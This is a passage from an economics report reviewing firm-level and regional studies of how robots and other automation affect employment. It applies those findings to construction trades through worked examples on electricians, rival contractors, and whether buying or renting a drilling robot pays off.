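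Adachi and colleagues also compared Japanese regions, so their results can be roughly compared with those from the other two countries. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers affected local areas, using the US figures they report.

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people employed | −1.7% | +0.1% | +1.9% |
| Share of population employed | −0.39 points | +0.01 points | +0.12 points |

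The two German figures and the Japanese figure for the share of the population employed are not statistically different from zero. In Japanese regions with more robots, that share hardly changed because population grew almost as fast as employment. If people moved there from elsewhere in the country, some of the job gain in those regions was matched by losses in other regions.

One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 1.9 percent rise in the number of workers and a 1.9 percent fall in average hours per worker, so total hours stayed about the same. Hourly pay rose by 4 percent. This still counts as amplifying work by this report's definition, because hours held steady at higher pay, but the result is much weaker than the rise in the number of workers alone suggests.

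### Why the results differ

Exports are one possible explanation. When a German car maker uses robots to cut prices, it can win sales from factories abroad, and the jobs lost there don't appear in German statistics. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in car making, a major export industry, accounted for the gains in German services. In Japan, however, cheaper robots had no measurable effect on exports, and the growth came from domestic sales. An industry can therefore add jobs without taking foreign customers if lower prices raise domestic demand enough.

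Labour institutions may also matter. In German regions with above-average union membership, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.26 percent fall in manufacturing employment, compared with 0.75 percent in the other regions. Factories in the more unionised regions were also more likely to keep their existing workers. But the difference in job losses is well within the margin of error, and Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of regions may differ in other ways. For Japan, Adachi and colleagues suggest that long-term contracts and company-level unions made workers less likely to resist robots, but they don't test this against the employment results.

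Job protection can explain why existing workers stayed at German factories, but not why business services hired more people or why Japanese manufacturers expanded. Both of those increases required customers to buy more.

Boustan and colleagues suggested in their 2022 draft that the type of task matters. CNC took over the work of fairly well-paid machinists, so it may have saved more money per task than robots that took over lower-paid assembly work. This could explain why CNC did less damage to total employment in the United States than robots did. It explains the differences between countries less convincingly, since German and Japanese factories also used robots for welding and assembly. Machinists can also take little reassurance from this argument, because the larger saving comes from replacing their work.

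Differences in method can't easily explain the gap between the United States and Germany, because the two studies are so similar. Japan is harder to compare. It adopted robots so early that no other country could serve as a benchmark, so Adachi and colleagues used prices. Japan also makes its own robots, according to a column from the research institute RIETI, but leaving out workers who make robots didn't change the main industry result.

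The best-supported explanation is how much customers bought as costs fell, although only the Japanese study measured both output and prices. Institutions seem to have more influence on who bears the losses. Neither fully explains the apparent change of sign within the United States.

### What carries over to building work

The export gains that may have helped Germany are largely unavailable to electricians and carpenters, because contractors can't export a finished building. If one contractor uses robots to bid lower, the contractors who lose work and any new customers are mostly in the same area. Factory-made walls and other prefabricated parts are an exception, since a factory can ship them and take work from carpenters in another region.

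The Japanese result is more relevant because it depended on domestic demand. But the manufacturers there sold finished products, while an electrician's work is a small part of a building. In the earlier example, a robot took over 4 of an electrician's 10 hours. If the robot was free and the customer bought the electrical work directly, an elasticity of 2.3 was enough to preserve electricians' hours. Japan's rough figure of 2.4 is just above that, but far below the 25 or so needed if developers responded only to the price of the whole building.

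Displaced metalworkers could also look for jobs in factories that CNC hadn't reached. Building workers displaced by robots may have fewer such options, because one machine that drills ceilings or marks out floors can do work for electricians, plumbers and carpenters. They are more likely to find work repairing occupied buildings, though an electrician who finishes offices may need more experience to find faults in old houses.

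German and Japanese job protection is also difficult to copy in construction because contractors hire by project. A car factory can retrain a welder and keep them in the same plant for 20 years, while a contractor who needs fewer electricians can hire fewer for the next project. Unions could still bargain over crew sizes or apprentice numbers across a whole area, but the evidence from factories doesn't show how well that would work on building sites.

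The robot studies contain almost no direct evidence about robots on construction sites. Construction is one of the 25 industries in the data that Dauth and colleagues used, but nearly all of the automation they analysed was in manufacturing. The data also count only machines that users can reprogram for several kinds of task, so a machine that can only drill might not be counted.

A regional comparison could suit building work better than manufacturing, because a contractor's rivals and customers are usually nearby. A study of cities would therefore capture the kinds of effects that spill over to other regions when factories automate. It would need records of where contractors use the robots, and counts of electricians and apprentices separate from those of other construction workers.

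## Firms that automate compared with firms that do not

Studies of industries and regions mostly estimate how exposed a group of firms is to a machine, so they can't show whether a particular contractor hired more electricians because it bought a robot. Studies of individual firms come closer because they record which firms bought a machine and when. Most find that adopters hire more people than other firms, but it is harder to show that the machine caused the hiring, or that rivals didn't lose as many jobs as the adopters gained.

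### How an event study works

An event study compares a firm's employment before and after it adopts a technology with employment over the same years at firms that have not adopted it or that adopt it later. Suppose a firm with 50 employees buys a robot and has 60 two years later, while similar firms without robots grow from 50 to 52. The adopter grew by 20 percent and the others by 4 percent, so the estimated effect is 16 percentage points, or eight jobs. The calculation relies on the assumption that the adopter would also have grown by 4 percent without the robot.

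The assumption often fails because firms buy machines when they expect to grow. Suppose the adopter had just won a large contract that would have required 15 more people without the robot but required only 10 with it. The firm hired five fewer people because of the robot, but the event study still shows a gain of eight jobs.

Researchers usually check whether adopters were already growing faster before they bought the machine. This check identifies a firm that had been expanding for years, but it misses one that received a large order in the same year that its robot arrived. Baksy and colleagues, who studied British plants, argue that such coincidences are unlikely because machines take months or years to plan and install. But a firm can also plan a purchase around growth it expects.

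Comparisons can also be biased because firms adopt in different years. If a firm that bought a robot three years ago is still growing because of it, comparing a new adopter with that firm understates the effect of the new adopter's robot. Baksy and colleagues therefore compared each adopter only with plants that had not yet adopted. They found that employment was about 6 percent higher four years after a plant's first CNC machine and about 8 percent higher four years after its first robot.

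### Job growth at adopters

*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased employment by more than 50 percent over the next 18 years, while firms that never used robots cut it by more than 20 percent. Much of this gap had other causes, since the adopters were larger and more productive before they had robots.

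To make the groups more alike, Koch and colleagues estimated each firm's chance of adopting robots from traits such as sales, recent growth and exports. They then gave more weight to adopters with a low estimated chance and to non-adopters with a high one. An adopter with a 20 percent chance, for example, counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2). With or without this weighting, adopters' output rose by almost 25 percent and their employment by about 10 percent within four years. Firms reported their robot use only every fourth year, so the true interval could be up to seven years. Average pay didn't change measurably. Weighting can't correct for factors missing from the survey data, such as a new contract.

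One way around this problem is to find firms that had a reason to automate unrelated to their own orders. In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) looked for such a reason in changes among French manufacturers' foreign machine suppliers. Suppose one food company has always bought its packaging machines from Germany and another from Italy. If German machines become better or cheaper, the first company has a new reason to automate even if its sales haven't changed. Aghion and colleagues inferred such improvements from suppliers' growing market shares in other European countries.

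Aghion and colleagues found that French firms whose equipment suppliers improved bought more equipment and then hired more people. A 10 percent increase in automation raised employment by about 4 percent. Event studies of manufacturers from 1995 to 2017 also showed employment growth, even among unskilled industrial workers. But the measure of automation included every kind of industrial equipment, from conveyors to robot arms, and some of it probably let factories produce more without taking over any worker's task.

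Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, compared Finnish manufacturers that won subsidies for new technology with applicants that didn't. Both groups wanted to invest, so they were more alike than adopters and non-adopters usually are. The researchers matched firms partly on the text of their applications, because words such as "machining centre" and "archipelago" helped to predict who won. They found that the technology increased employment and left the mix of skills unchanged. The result could still be too favourable if officials picked firms with better prospects.

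The Finnish firms mostly used the technology to make new kinds of product, and seldom to replace workers on existing ones. ETLA, a Finnish research institute, explains that many of the country's manufacturers specialise in flexible, high-value production, where machines help them compete on quality and reliable delivery. With a ceiling-drilling robot, by contrast, the customer gets the same anchors as with manual drilling, so the contractor gains new work mainly by charging less or finishing sooner.

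Only about 8 percent of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, according to *Robot Adoption at German Plants*. In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of plants to social security records and followed 116 plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Employment at these plants rose by about 5 percent in the year of adoption, compared with plants that never adopted robots, and hiring rose by 24 percent.

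No occupation or age group at the German plants that adopted robots lost jobs overall. The number of workers doing simple manual tasks stayed the same, but more of them left and more were hired, so some individuals may have lost their jobs because of the robots even though their group didn't shrink. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for total employment may be too high, because rising demand can lead a plant to buy robots and hire at the same time. They add that demand alone wouldn't explain the extra turnover. Their results stop one year after adoption, which is too early to see a slow reorganisation of the work.

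American plants show the largest gain. *Robots and Work* reports that employment at plants that adopted robots rose by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2022, relative to plants in the same industry and labour market that did not. Job postings rose by about 150 percent.

### A French study that finds job losses

Firms can hire more workers when they buy robots, even if the robots reduce the need for workers. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen, using customs records for French manufacturers from 1994 to 2013. Of 57,110 firms, 859 imported a robot at least once. In a simple comparison, employment is about 11 percent higher once a firm has imported a robot, which is the usual result.

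The timing makes that result look doubtful. Adopters had already grown by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the four years before the purchase year. They gained another 5 percent in that year, and then the growth stopped. Five years after the purchase, they were about 3 percent above their relative level in the year before it, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues then looked for differences in automation that didn't come from demand:

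1. They scored each industry by how much of its capital consisted of imported robots at the start of the period. Car parts scored high and winemaking low.
2. They estimated the share of each firm's 1994 workforce in jobs that robots could do, such as welding, painting and assembly.
3. They multiplied the two figures to get the firm's exposure. A firm with many welders is highly exposed only if robots suit its industry.
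4. They compared long-run employment growth at firms with more and less exposure. They also confirmed that the more exposed firms were more likely to import robots later.

The growth rates in this table are invented, but they reproduce the size of the main result.

| | 20% of jobs replaceable | 52% of jobs replaceable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry that suits robots poorly | −1.00% a year | −1.64% a year | −0.64 points |
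| Industry that suits robots well | −1.00% a year | −2.00% a year | −1.00 points |

Firms with many replaceable jobs shrink faster in both industries, perhaps because manual factory work was declining for other reasons. But in the industry that suits robots, they fall behind by an extra 0.36 percentage points a year, which Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute to robots. Over ten years, this extra loss adds up to about 3.5 percent of jobs. Orders that a firm won in 2005 can't have influenced its exposure, because that depends on the firm's workforce and industry a decade earlier.

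Firms that started importing robots grew about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than others. Bonfiglioli and colleagues split this difference into a gain of about 5.2 points from firms that automated because demand was rising and a loss of about 2.8 points from automation explained by exposure.

The split is very uncertain. Exposure explains only about 5 percent of the variation in which firms adopted, and Bonfiglioli and colleagues scale their result down to allow for this. The unscaled result implies that a firm that adopted purely because of its exposure would lose about 40 percent of its jobs every year, which is hard to believe and suggests that exposure also affects employment in other ways.

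The estimated job loss is just as large when the analysis excludes every firm that imported robots. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find this reassuring, because firms can buy robots from French dealers without appearing in the customs records. But the exposed firms might also have shrunk because their rivals automated, or because cheap imports hurt the same kinds of factory. The job loss is no longer statistically significant when they use a broader range of machinery or industry-level robot counts from the United States.

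Aghion and colleagues may have found gains in the same country partly because they studied a broader range of machinery. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think general equipment complements workers more than robots do. If so, a drilling robot, which is designed to take over a task, is closer to the kind of machine associated with losses.

Prices may also matter. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that exposure raised value added per worker but had no clear effect on sales, and they suggest that firms may have kept some of the savings as higher profit margins. Aghion and colleagues found that consumer prices fell and sales rose, which would support hiring.

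### What happens at rival firms

Even if robots caused a firm to grow, the trade as a whole may have lost work. Suppose an electrical contractor with 40 electricians starts using drilling robots, bids lower and grows to 50, while its local rivals lose more than 10 electricians between them.

| | Electricians before | Electricians after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Rivals | 150 | 135 | −15 |
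| Whole local trade | 190 | 185 | −5 |

The adopter grew by 25 percent and its rivals shrank by 10 percent. An event study that compared the adopter with its rivals would show an effect of 35 percentage points, because it would add their losses to the adopter's gain. The trade as a whole lost nearly 3 percent of its jobs.

Customers in this example ordered more wiring when prices fell. If the robot cuts the time to wire a floor from 40 hours to 32, as in the first example in this report, 50 electricians with robots do the work of 62.5 without them. Adding the rivals' 135 electricians brings the total to the work of 197.5, about 4 percent more than the original 190 did. The increase would have had to be about 7 percent to keep all 190 employed.

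If the 15 lost jobs were spread over 100 rivals, each rival would barely change, so the event study would estimate the effect on the adopter almost correctly. But the trade would still have five fewer jobs, so researchers have to look for losses among rivals separately.

In Spain, Koch and colleagues found that when robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs, and more of them closed. The job losses weren't statistically significant when the researchers instead measured robot use by the number of robots in the industry.

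In France, Aghion and colleagues found that when a firm automated, employment fell at its competitors but rose in the industry as a whole. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, find that industry employment rises only in industries that face import competition, where some of the lost jobs are in other countries. Baksy and colleagues cite another French study, by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, in which competitors also lost jobs but industry employment fell.

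*Robots and Work* reports that in the United States, losses at non-adopters offset the gains at adopters, leaving almost no change across the industry. The 15 percent gain at adopters therefore partly reflects losses at the plants they were compared with.

Baksy and colleagues found the opposite in Britain. To measure the effect on rivals, they repeated their event study using the total employment of all other plants in the adopter's narrowly defined industry. Four years after a plant adopted CNC, its rivals' employment was about 3 percent higher. The estimate for robots was also positive but not statistically significant.

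Rivals can gain if lower prices expand the whole market or if they copy the adopter's methods. But the estimate seems too large for one plant to have caused. For example, if a plant with 80 employees grows by 6 percent, it adds about five jobs, while a 3 percent rise among rivals with 5,000 employees in total adds 150. More likely, many plants were adopting at about the same time, or demand was rising for all of them. Baksy and colleagues allowed for recent growth and found no sign that rivals had been growing unusually fast beforehand, but they acknowledge they can't prove cause and effect.

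Job losses at rival firms may also explain why two German findings appear to conflict. Dauth and colleagues found that factories in regions with more robots hired fewer young people, while Deng and colleagues found that plants that adopted robots employed about 11 percent more workers under 35 than they otherwise would have. Deng and colleagues suggest that the regional losses occurred at plants without robots, and the number of young workers at their comparison plants did fall. An apprentice's prospects could therefore depend on whether their employer uses robots.

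The French result is the most worrying for building contractors because their rivals are mostly local, so few of the losses would fall on foreign firms. The Spanish and American results suggest that a contractor may need a robot just to keep its share of the work.

### Skilled production workers

Total employment can rise at a firm that automates while its skilled production workers gain nothing, because a growing firm also hires engineers, managers and office staff. Few of the studies separate skilled tradespeople from other production workers.

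Deng and colleagues come closest to measuring skilled tradespeople, with a group they call qualified manual workers. Employment in this group rose by about 6 percent at adopters, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Gains were clearer for technicians, engineers and managers. In Spain, employment in adopters' manufacturing establishments rose by roughly 10 percent, but this figure covers both skilled and unskilled staff.

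Bonfiglioli and colleagues use assumptions about what robots can do to rate unskilled industrial workers as 71 percent replaceable, skilled industrial workers as 38 percent and skilled artisans as 25 percent. Firms that rely on skilled workers therefore count as less exposed to robots, but the study doesn't show whether the jobs they lost were skilled or unskilled.

Employers may also look for different skills in the production workers they keep. *The Effects of Robots on the Workplace* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2024) found that most jobs at American firms that adopted robots kept the same mix of skills, but that employers asked for more production, maintenance, repair and programming skills in the part of the plant with the robots. This could favour a machinist or electrician who can keep the robots working.

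When British plants bought their first CNC machine, production workers' share of jobs didn't change, so their number increased as the plants grew. When plants that already had CNC machines bought more, total employment rose by about 9 percent within four years, but production workers' share of production, engineering and design jobs fell by about 8 percentage points within six years.

Suppose such a plant has 100 people in these jobs, 80 of them in production. If the total grows to 109 and the production share falls to 72 percent, 78 production workers remain, and all the growth is in engineers and designers. Baksy and colleagues suggest that plants first fit a new machine into their existing way of working and reorganise around it only with experience. The American valve plants, many of which already had CNC machines, also lost production workers when they bought new ones. A contractor's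 experience with its first drilling robot may therefore be a poor guide to how many electricians it will need once it has a fleet.

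## What automation has done for small firms

Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, found that small firms in Portugal added hours of work after they automated, while large firms cut them. Most trade businesses are small, so an average across all firms that automate may be a poor guide for them.

### Small and large firms in Portugal

Tiedtke combined customs and employment records for 2004 to 2021. Portugal makes hardly any automation equipment, so imports are a reasonable sign of which firms bought it. A typical firm's biggest year accounts for about 75 percent of its total imports of this equipment. Tiedtke treated that year as the moment of automation and used an event study to compare each firm with others that automated later. Small firms had 1 to 49 employees in the year before the purchase, and large firms had 50 or more.

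| | Firms | Average change in hours | Change after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 11,956 | +16% | +21% |
| Large firms | 2,764 | −16% | −25% |
| All, counting each firm equally | 14,720 | +9% | +10% |
| All, weighted by hours worked | 14,720 | −16% | −23% |

The table converts Tiedtke's log changes into ordinary percentages. In the paper, the average weighted fall appears as 17 percent.

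The last two rows have opposite signs because most adopters are small but most jobs are in large firms. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 400. If each small firm grows by 16 percent and the large one shrinks by 16 percent, average growth across the ten firms is about 13 percent, but total employment falls by 10 percent.

Part of the gap between small and large firms may come from how the study sorts them. A contractor whose workforce varies between 45 and 55 counts as small after a slow year, when it is likely to grow anyway, and as large after a busy one, when it is likely to shrink. There is some sign of this in the results, since large firms had grown by about 3 percent compared with later adopters leading up to the purchase, and small firms had shrunk slightly. When Tiedtke instead sorted firms by their size in the first year of the data, the pattern remained but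 the effects were somewhat smaller.

The equipment was also varied. Computers and other data-processing machines made up 40 to 50 percent of the imports by value, CNC machines and similar equipment made up over a quarter, and industrial robots made up a tiny share. Small firms added hours with all five types of technology that Tiedtke examined, but the main result is mostly about computers, machine tools and networked sensors.

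### Less-educated workers gained most

In Portugal, the hours of less-educated, blue-collar and routine manual workers rose most after automation, while those of engineers and other technical professionals didn't change measurably. At large firms, technical professionals lost more hours than any other group. Economists often expect automation to favour engineers over manual workers instead. Tiedtke considered whether firms might have trained their manual workers to do more skilled jobs, but found no increase in training costs per worker.

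An American machine shop shows how this can happen. For *Manufacturing in America* (2020), Berger, Sanneman and colleagues visited 44 manufacturers, 34 of which had fewer than 500 employees. One was a family metalworking firm that still used milling machines from the 1940s. Very experienced machinists needed about 20 hours to set these up for each job. Younger machinists could learn in an eight-week course to set up the firm's new CNC machines in a few hours. The firm grew from 15 workers to 55 in about a decade. It also kept the old machines, so its experienced machinists still had work.

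This fits Autor and Thompson's theory that a machine opens an occupation to less-trained people when it takes over the expert tasks. Tiedtke's categories don't separate skilled trades from other manual work, so we can't tell from the Portuguese figures whether machinists or electricians shared in the gain. Some small firms hire more highly trained people instead. A pipe-repair company that Berger and colleagues visited had two engineers in 2012 and hired seven more to develop new products.

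### The trade businesses missing from the data

Tiedtke left out the self-employed and counted only firms that imported automation equipment themselves as adopters, about 7 percent of Portuguese firms by 2021. Companies had to report purchases from other EU countries only if their total EU imports exceeded a threshold, €350,000 in 2015. A five-person contractor whose only import that year was a €60,000 machine from Germany wouldn't have appeared in those records, nor would one that bought the machine from a Portuguese dealer.

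Dealers brought in only 8.5 percent of the equipment by value, which Tiedtke takes as evidence that they matter little, but small firms' purchases could be numerous and still add up to little money. *Integrators and Robot Adoption* (Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues, 2025) used Hungarian tax records of sales between firms to identify firms that bought from robot integrators, companies that adapt robots to a customer's work and install them. About 95 percent of robot adopters used an integrator, and those adopters were smaller than the ones that imported robots directly. Import records can therefore miss most adopters, especially small ones.

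The "small" firms in the Portuguese study are thus mainly importers with employees. Adopters of all sizes averaged 55 employees, compared with 15 at importers that didn't automate. Even among small adopters, the estimated gain at firms more than 15 years old was too imprecise to rule out no effect. That age group would include many established family contractors.

### Italy, the Netherlands and the United States

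The same pattern appears in Italy, with much smaller effects. *The dynamics of automation adoption* (Cuzzola and Moschella, 2025) reports that between 2011 and 2019, small firms were about 5 percent larger five years after a burst of automation imports, while medium and large firms were about 4 percent smaller. Firms that didn't automate lost sales and jobs, and total employment in the affected industries fell slightly.

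In an earlier working paper from the same project, by Bisio, Cuzzola and colleagues (2023), the growth came from firms with fewer than 20 employees, and those with 20 to 49 showed no clear change. The researchers sorted firms by their size in the first year of the data, which reduces the problem of slack and busy years. Adopters' sales dipped at first, which makes it less likely that a sudden rise in demand caused both the purchase and the hiring. But like the Portuguese study, this one excludes the self-employed. For most of the period, it also excludes firms that imported less than €400,000 a year.

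Dutch data cover firms' spending on automation, imported or not. The Public Policy Institute's *Automation and Employment* (2025) summarises a study of 35,580 firms by the economist James Bessen and colleagues. Employment didn't change significantly at firms with more than 500 workers. At smaller firms it changed by about 20 percent after four years, apparently downwards. This looks like the opposite of the Portuguese result, but both could be right if the Dutch losses came mainly from firms with 50 to 499 workers, which Tiedtke counts as large.

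American businesses that adopted technologies such as robotics and AI most often reported no change in their number of workers, according to *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025). The survey relies on employers' own judgement. Still, more than half of US companies with employees have fewer than five, so the result probably reflects many small firms, and it is hard to reconcile with a typical gain of 16 percent.

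Together, the studies give moderate evidence that small adopters grow more than large ones, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### Why small adopters might grow

A small firm can grow a lot even if its market doesn't. A contractor with 1 percent of the local market can double in size by underbidding rivals for another 1 percent. A contractor with 40 percent has far fewer rivals' jobs left to win, so it depends more on customers ordering extra work. Demand for one small firm's work is much more elastic than demand for the whole trade's, so the growth of small adopters is weak evidence that a machine amplifies the trade. The losses at Italian firms that didn't automate suggest that some of that growth came at their expense.

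Berger and colleagues found that many small manufacturers bought a machine only when they expected a job that needed it. One bought its third robotic welding cell for a job that covered most of the down payment, and then hired people to work on the new equipment. Because the demand came before the machine, some of the hiring may have come from rising demand and not from the robot, as may also be true of the French firms that Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied.

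Owners of small firms may also have less reason to cut jobs. For *Redeployment or Robocalypse*, Waldman-Brown (2020) interviewed 21 owners of mostly small and mid-sized metalworking firms in Ohio. None had laid anyone off because of automation since 2012. When a machine took over a task, they moved the worker to a different task. But welding and loading robots led to fewer new hires, and several owners expected automation to reduce their workforce in future. Ohio's manufacturers were booming at the time and struggling to find workers. The interviews also left out firms that had closed, including any that had lost their customers to more automated rivals.

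### Why few small firms have robots

*The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (MIT Industrial Performance Center, 2022) points out that many people fear robots even though most American factories, especially small ones, have few or none. Apart from one car-parts supplier with 105 robots, the small and mid-sized manufacturers that Berger and colleagues visited had bought a total of only five robots in five years. Nearly all had bought other new equipment or software, so they weren't avoiding technology in general.

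Official surveys show how steeply robot use rises with size. Figures from National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services* cover 2016 to 2018:

| Employees | Share of US companies using robots |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.2% |
| 5–9 | 1.8% |
| 10–19 | 2.5% |
| 20–49 | 2.8% |
| 50–99 | 5.0% |

In the 2023 round of the Annual Business Survey, as reported in The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought*, 0.8 percent of firms with one to four employees used robots, compared with 21.5 percent of those with at least 25,000. Many tiny firms are law offices or shops that have no use for a robot, but even among firms that considered robots relevant to their business, only about a fifth of the smallest used them, compared with about four-fifths of the largest. Use of specialised software varied much less with size, from 78 percent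 of the smallest firms that considered it relevant to 92 percent of the largest. The figures for the very largest firms are based on small numbers, but the Economic Census shows a similar pattern among factories, with robots in 1.6 percent of those with up to five workers and 41 percent of those with 1,000 or more.

*Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports that 1.23 percent of establishments in building and installation used robots in 2018. Across all industries, plant size was the most reliable predictor of robot adoption. The top 5 percent of users owned about half of all robots.

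The main obstacle for small firms is the cost of installing a robot, which hardly depends on how much the robot is used. Manufacturers told Berger and colleagues that the robot itself is only about a quarter of that cost. The rest goes on programming and on building surrounding equipment such as conveyors, cameras and safety fences. A firm that makes one part for years can spread the cost over a million units, but a shop that makes 200 different parts may have to pay some of it again for each one. Rich Gent, whose family machine shop employs 55 people, told Reuters that robots make sense in big factories that repeat the same work, "but not for us" (*The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized factories*, carried by Lincoln Daily News).

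Uncertain orders add to the problem. One owner told Berger and colleagues that he would have bought a robot if he had known how much he would eventually sell to Tesla, but Tesla made no long-term commitment. Skills are another obstacle. An Arizona company took almost seven years to work out which single operation its robot could do well. In *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized factories*, the Cyprus Mail's copy of the same Reuters story, a technology specialist at an industry group said that software was making robots easier to program but too few people could do the work. Firms can hire an integrator instead, but many owners distrusted integrators and feared that they would pass on what they learned to competitors.

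### Buying or renting a robot

Suppose a five-person electrical contractor is deciding whether to buy or rent a drilling robot. The Bulwark's *Rent-a-Robot and Our Tight Labor Market* puts the rental price of factory robots at about $8 an hour and the purchase price at up to $125,000. These prices are stand-ins, since a construction-site robot may cost more or less, and the other figures in this example are invented.

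If the robot lasts five years and costs $5,000 a year to maintain, owning it costs $30,000 a year, ignoring interest and resale value. Each hour it drills saves an hour of an electrician's time but takes 12 minutes of attention. At $50 an hour for labour, that is a saving of $40. Buying therefore pays only if

hours of use a year > 30,000 ÷ 40 = 750

A five-person firm that works 8,000 hours a year could reach 750 hours of drilling if it wired only new offices and spent a quarter of its time drilling. If offices were only a tenth of its work, it would have about 200 hours of drilling and would lose $22,000 a year by buying.

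Renting the robot at $8 an hour saves the contractor $32 for every hour of use, no matter how few hours it is used. But a rental company has the same costs as any other owner. To cover $30,000 a year at $8 an hour, it would have to rent the robot out for 3,750 hours, or nearly two full shifts. That is possible in a factory, but a site robot also has to travel between jobs and wait for ceilings to be ready. If it worked only 1,000 hours a year, the rental company would need to charge $30 an hour. The table shows the contractor's yearly gain or loss compared with drilling by hand.

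| Hours of use a year | Buy | Rent at $8 an hour | Rent at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −$22,000 | +$6,400 | +$2,000 |
| 750 | $0 | +$24,000 | +$7,500 |
| 1,000 | +$10,000 | +$32,000 | +$10,000 |
| 1,500 | +$30,000 | +$48,000 | +$15,000 |

At the higher rental price, the contractor should rent for less than 1,000 hours of use a year and buy for more. Delivery charges would make renting uneconomic on the smallest jobs. If each delivery and set-up cost $400, renting at $30 an hour would pay only on jobs with more than 40 hours of drilling. At $8 an hour, the threshold would be about 13 hours.

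Renting works because several contractors share one robot, so each needs only a fraction of the hours that would justify buying it. It works less well if they all need the robot at the same time, as when several office projects reach the same stage. The model that Békés and colleagues use to explain why smaller firms turn to integrators has the same trade-off. In it, integrators reduce the fixed cost of a robot but make each unit of output more expensive.

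The calculation also assumes that the contractor can use the hours it saves. On 200 hours of drilling, the robot frees 160 hours of electricians' time, about a tenth of one person's year. A firm with a backlog can bill those hours to other customers. A five-person firm with no backlog saves nothing unless it cuts its employees' hours, which gives small firms another reason to automate when they are already growing. A large contractor, with 200 electricians for example, can profit from the robot without growing, because it can hire slightly fewer people for its next project.

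### Will robots help small firms compete?

Cheap general-purpose robots could let small firms compete with large ones, much as electric motors once let small workshops run powered machines. For that to happen, both the price of the robot and the cost of preparing it for each job have to fall. If the robot is a quarter of the $125,000 in the example, halving its price only reduces the hours needed to justify buying it from 750 to about 670. A robot that could drill in the morning and pull cable in the afternoon would help more, because it would be in use for more of the year. So would one that an electrician could set up in a few minutes without a programmer. MIT roboticist Julie Shah argues that changing how robots are programmed and integrated could bring collaborative robots, which work directly with people, to more small firms, according to MIT Sloan. Small firms widely use specialised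 software, which suggests that they adopt technology when it is easy to install.

Fleets could instead favour firms with capital and steady work if preparing sites and managing robots remained largely a fixed cost, or if rental companies couldn't keep their machines busy enough to charge low prices. A contractor with ten similar office towers could move its robots from one to the next, while a small firm's robot would sit idle between jobs. Large American factories have already pulled ahead of smaller ones in a similar way. Berger and colleagues report that sales per worker in plants with over 500 workers were about 22 percent higher than in smaller plants in the early 1970s, and 96 percent higher by 2012. Robots can't explain much of the gap, since even large plants had few.

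A technology can also become cheap without closing the gap between large and small firms. According to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), 55 percent of large EU firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17 percent of small ones. Adoption had grown among small firms too, but the gap had widened from 24 to 38 percentage points in two years.

More flexible robots could hurt small suppliers. Large manufacturers buy many parts from small shops because making a few of each in-house costs too much. Some of the German companies that Berger and colleagues visited wanted machines that could make a single item economically, and one had begun making battery packs it used to buy. In construction, a general contractor with its own drilling robots could do the drilling for every trade and pay the electrical contractor only for the wiring.

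For now, the adoption figures fit the second forecast better, particularly for large, repetitive new buildings. Small contractors have a better chance in repairs and alterations, where large firms can't spread the cost of preparation over many identical rooms either. On bigger jobs, small contractors will probably depend on renting robots, which could keep them in business without making them richer, especially if the supplier has few competitors.

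## Records that follow individual workers

A contractor that buys a robot can grow while some of its existing workers end up worse off. Suppose four helpers leave because the robot now does their drilling, and the contractor hires six electricians. The firm has gained two jobs and its average pay has probably risen, but neither figure includes what the four helpers earned afterwards.

A trade can also take in fewer newcomers while everyone already in it keeps their job. If a trade has 1,000 members who each work for 40 years, about 25 retire and 25 join every year. If contractors cut the intake to 15, the trade shrinks by ten people a year, all through retirement. After five years it has 950 members, none of whom has lost work to a machine, but 50 young people who would have joined have had to do something else.

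Economists link employers' records to tax or social security records so they can follow individual workers from job to job.

### Dutch workers whose tasks robots can do

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed about 333,000 people who worked in Dutch industry at some point between 2009 and 2020. They counted a firm as a robot adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. Only 218 of 46,914 firms qualified, but they employed about 7 percent of the workers.

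Compared with similar firms, firms that adopted robots increased their output by about 15 percent and their total hours worked by about 4 percent. To see which workers gained, Acemoglu and colleagues separated those whose tasks robots can do from everyone else. They classified workers in three ways: by whether they had a routine blue-collar job, by whether their job title mentioned something robots do, such as welding, and by whether they had left education after secondary school. The table shows how hourly pay changed after a firm adopted robots, with the estimates converted into ordinary percentages.

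| Affected group | Affected workers | Other workers | Affected workers, following the same people | Other workers, following the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blue-collar | −5.3% | +3.5% | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Job title matches a robot task | −5.9% | +3.3% | −1.4% | +1.4% |
| Low education | −6.7% | +5.0% | −1.3% | +1.8% |

The estimates shrink when the researchers follow the same people, because the firms that adopted robots already employed people with high earning potential in the jobs that robots can't do. Ignoring this means counting part of an existing pay gap as an effect of the robots.

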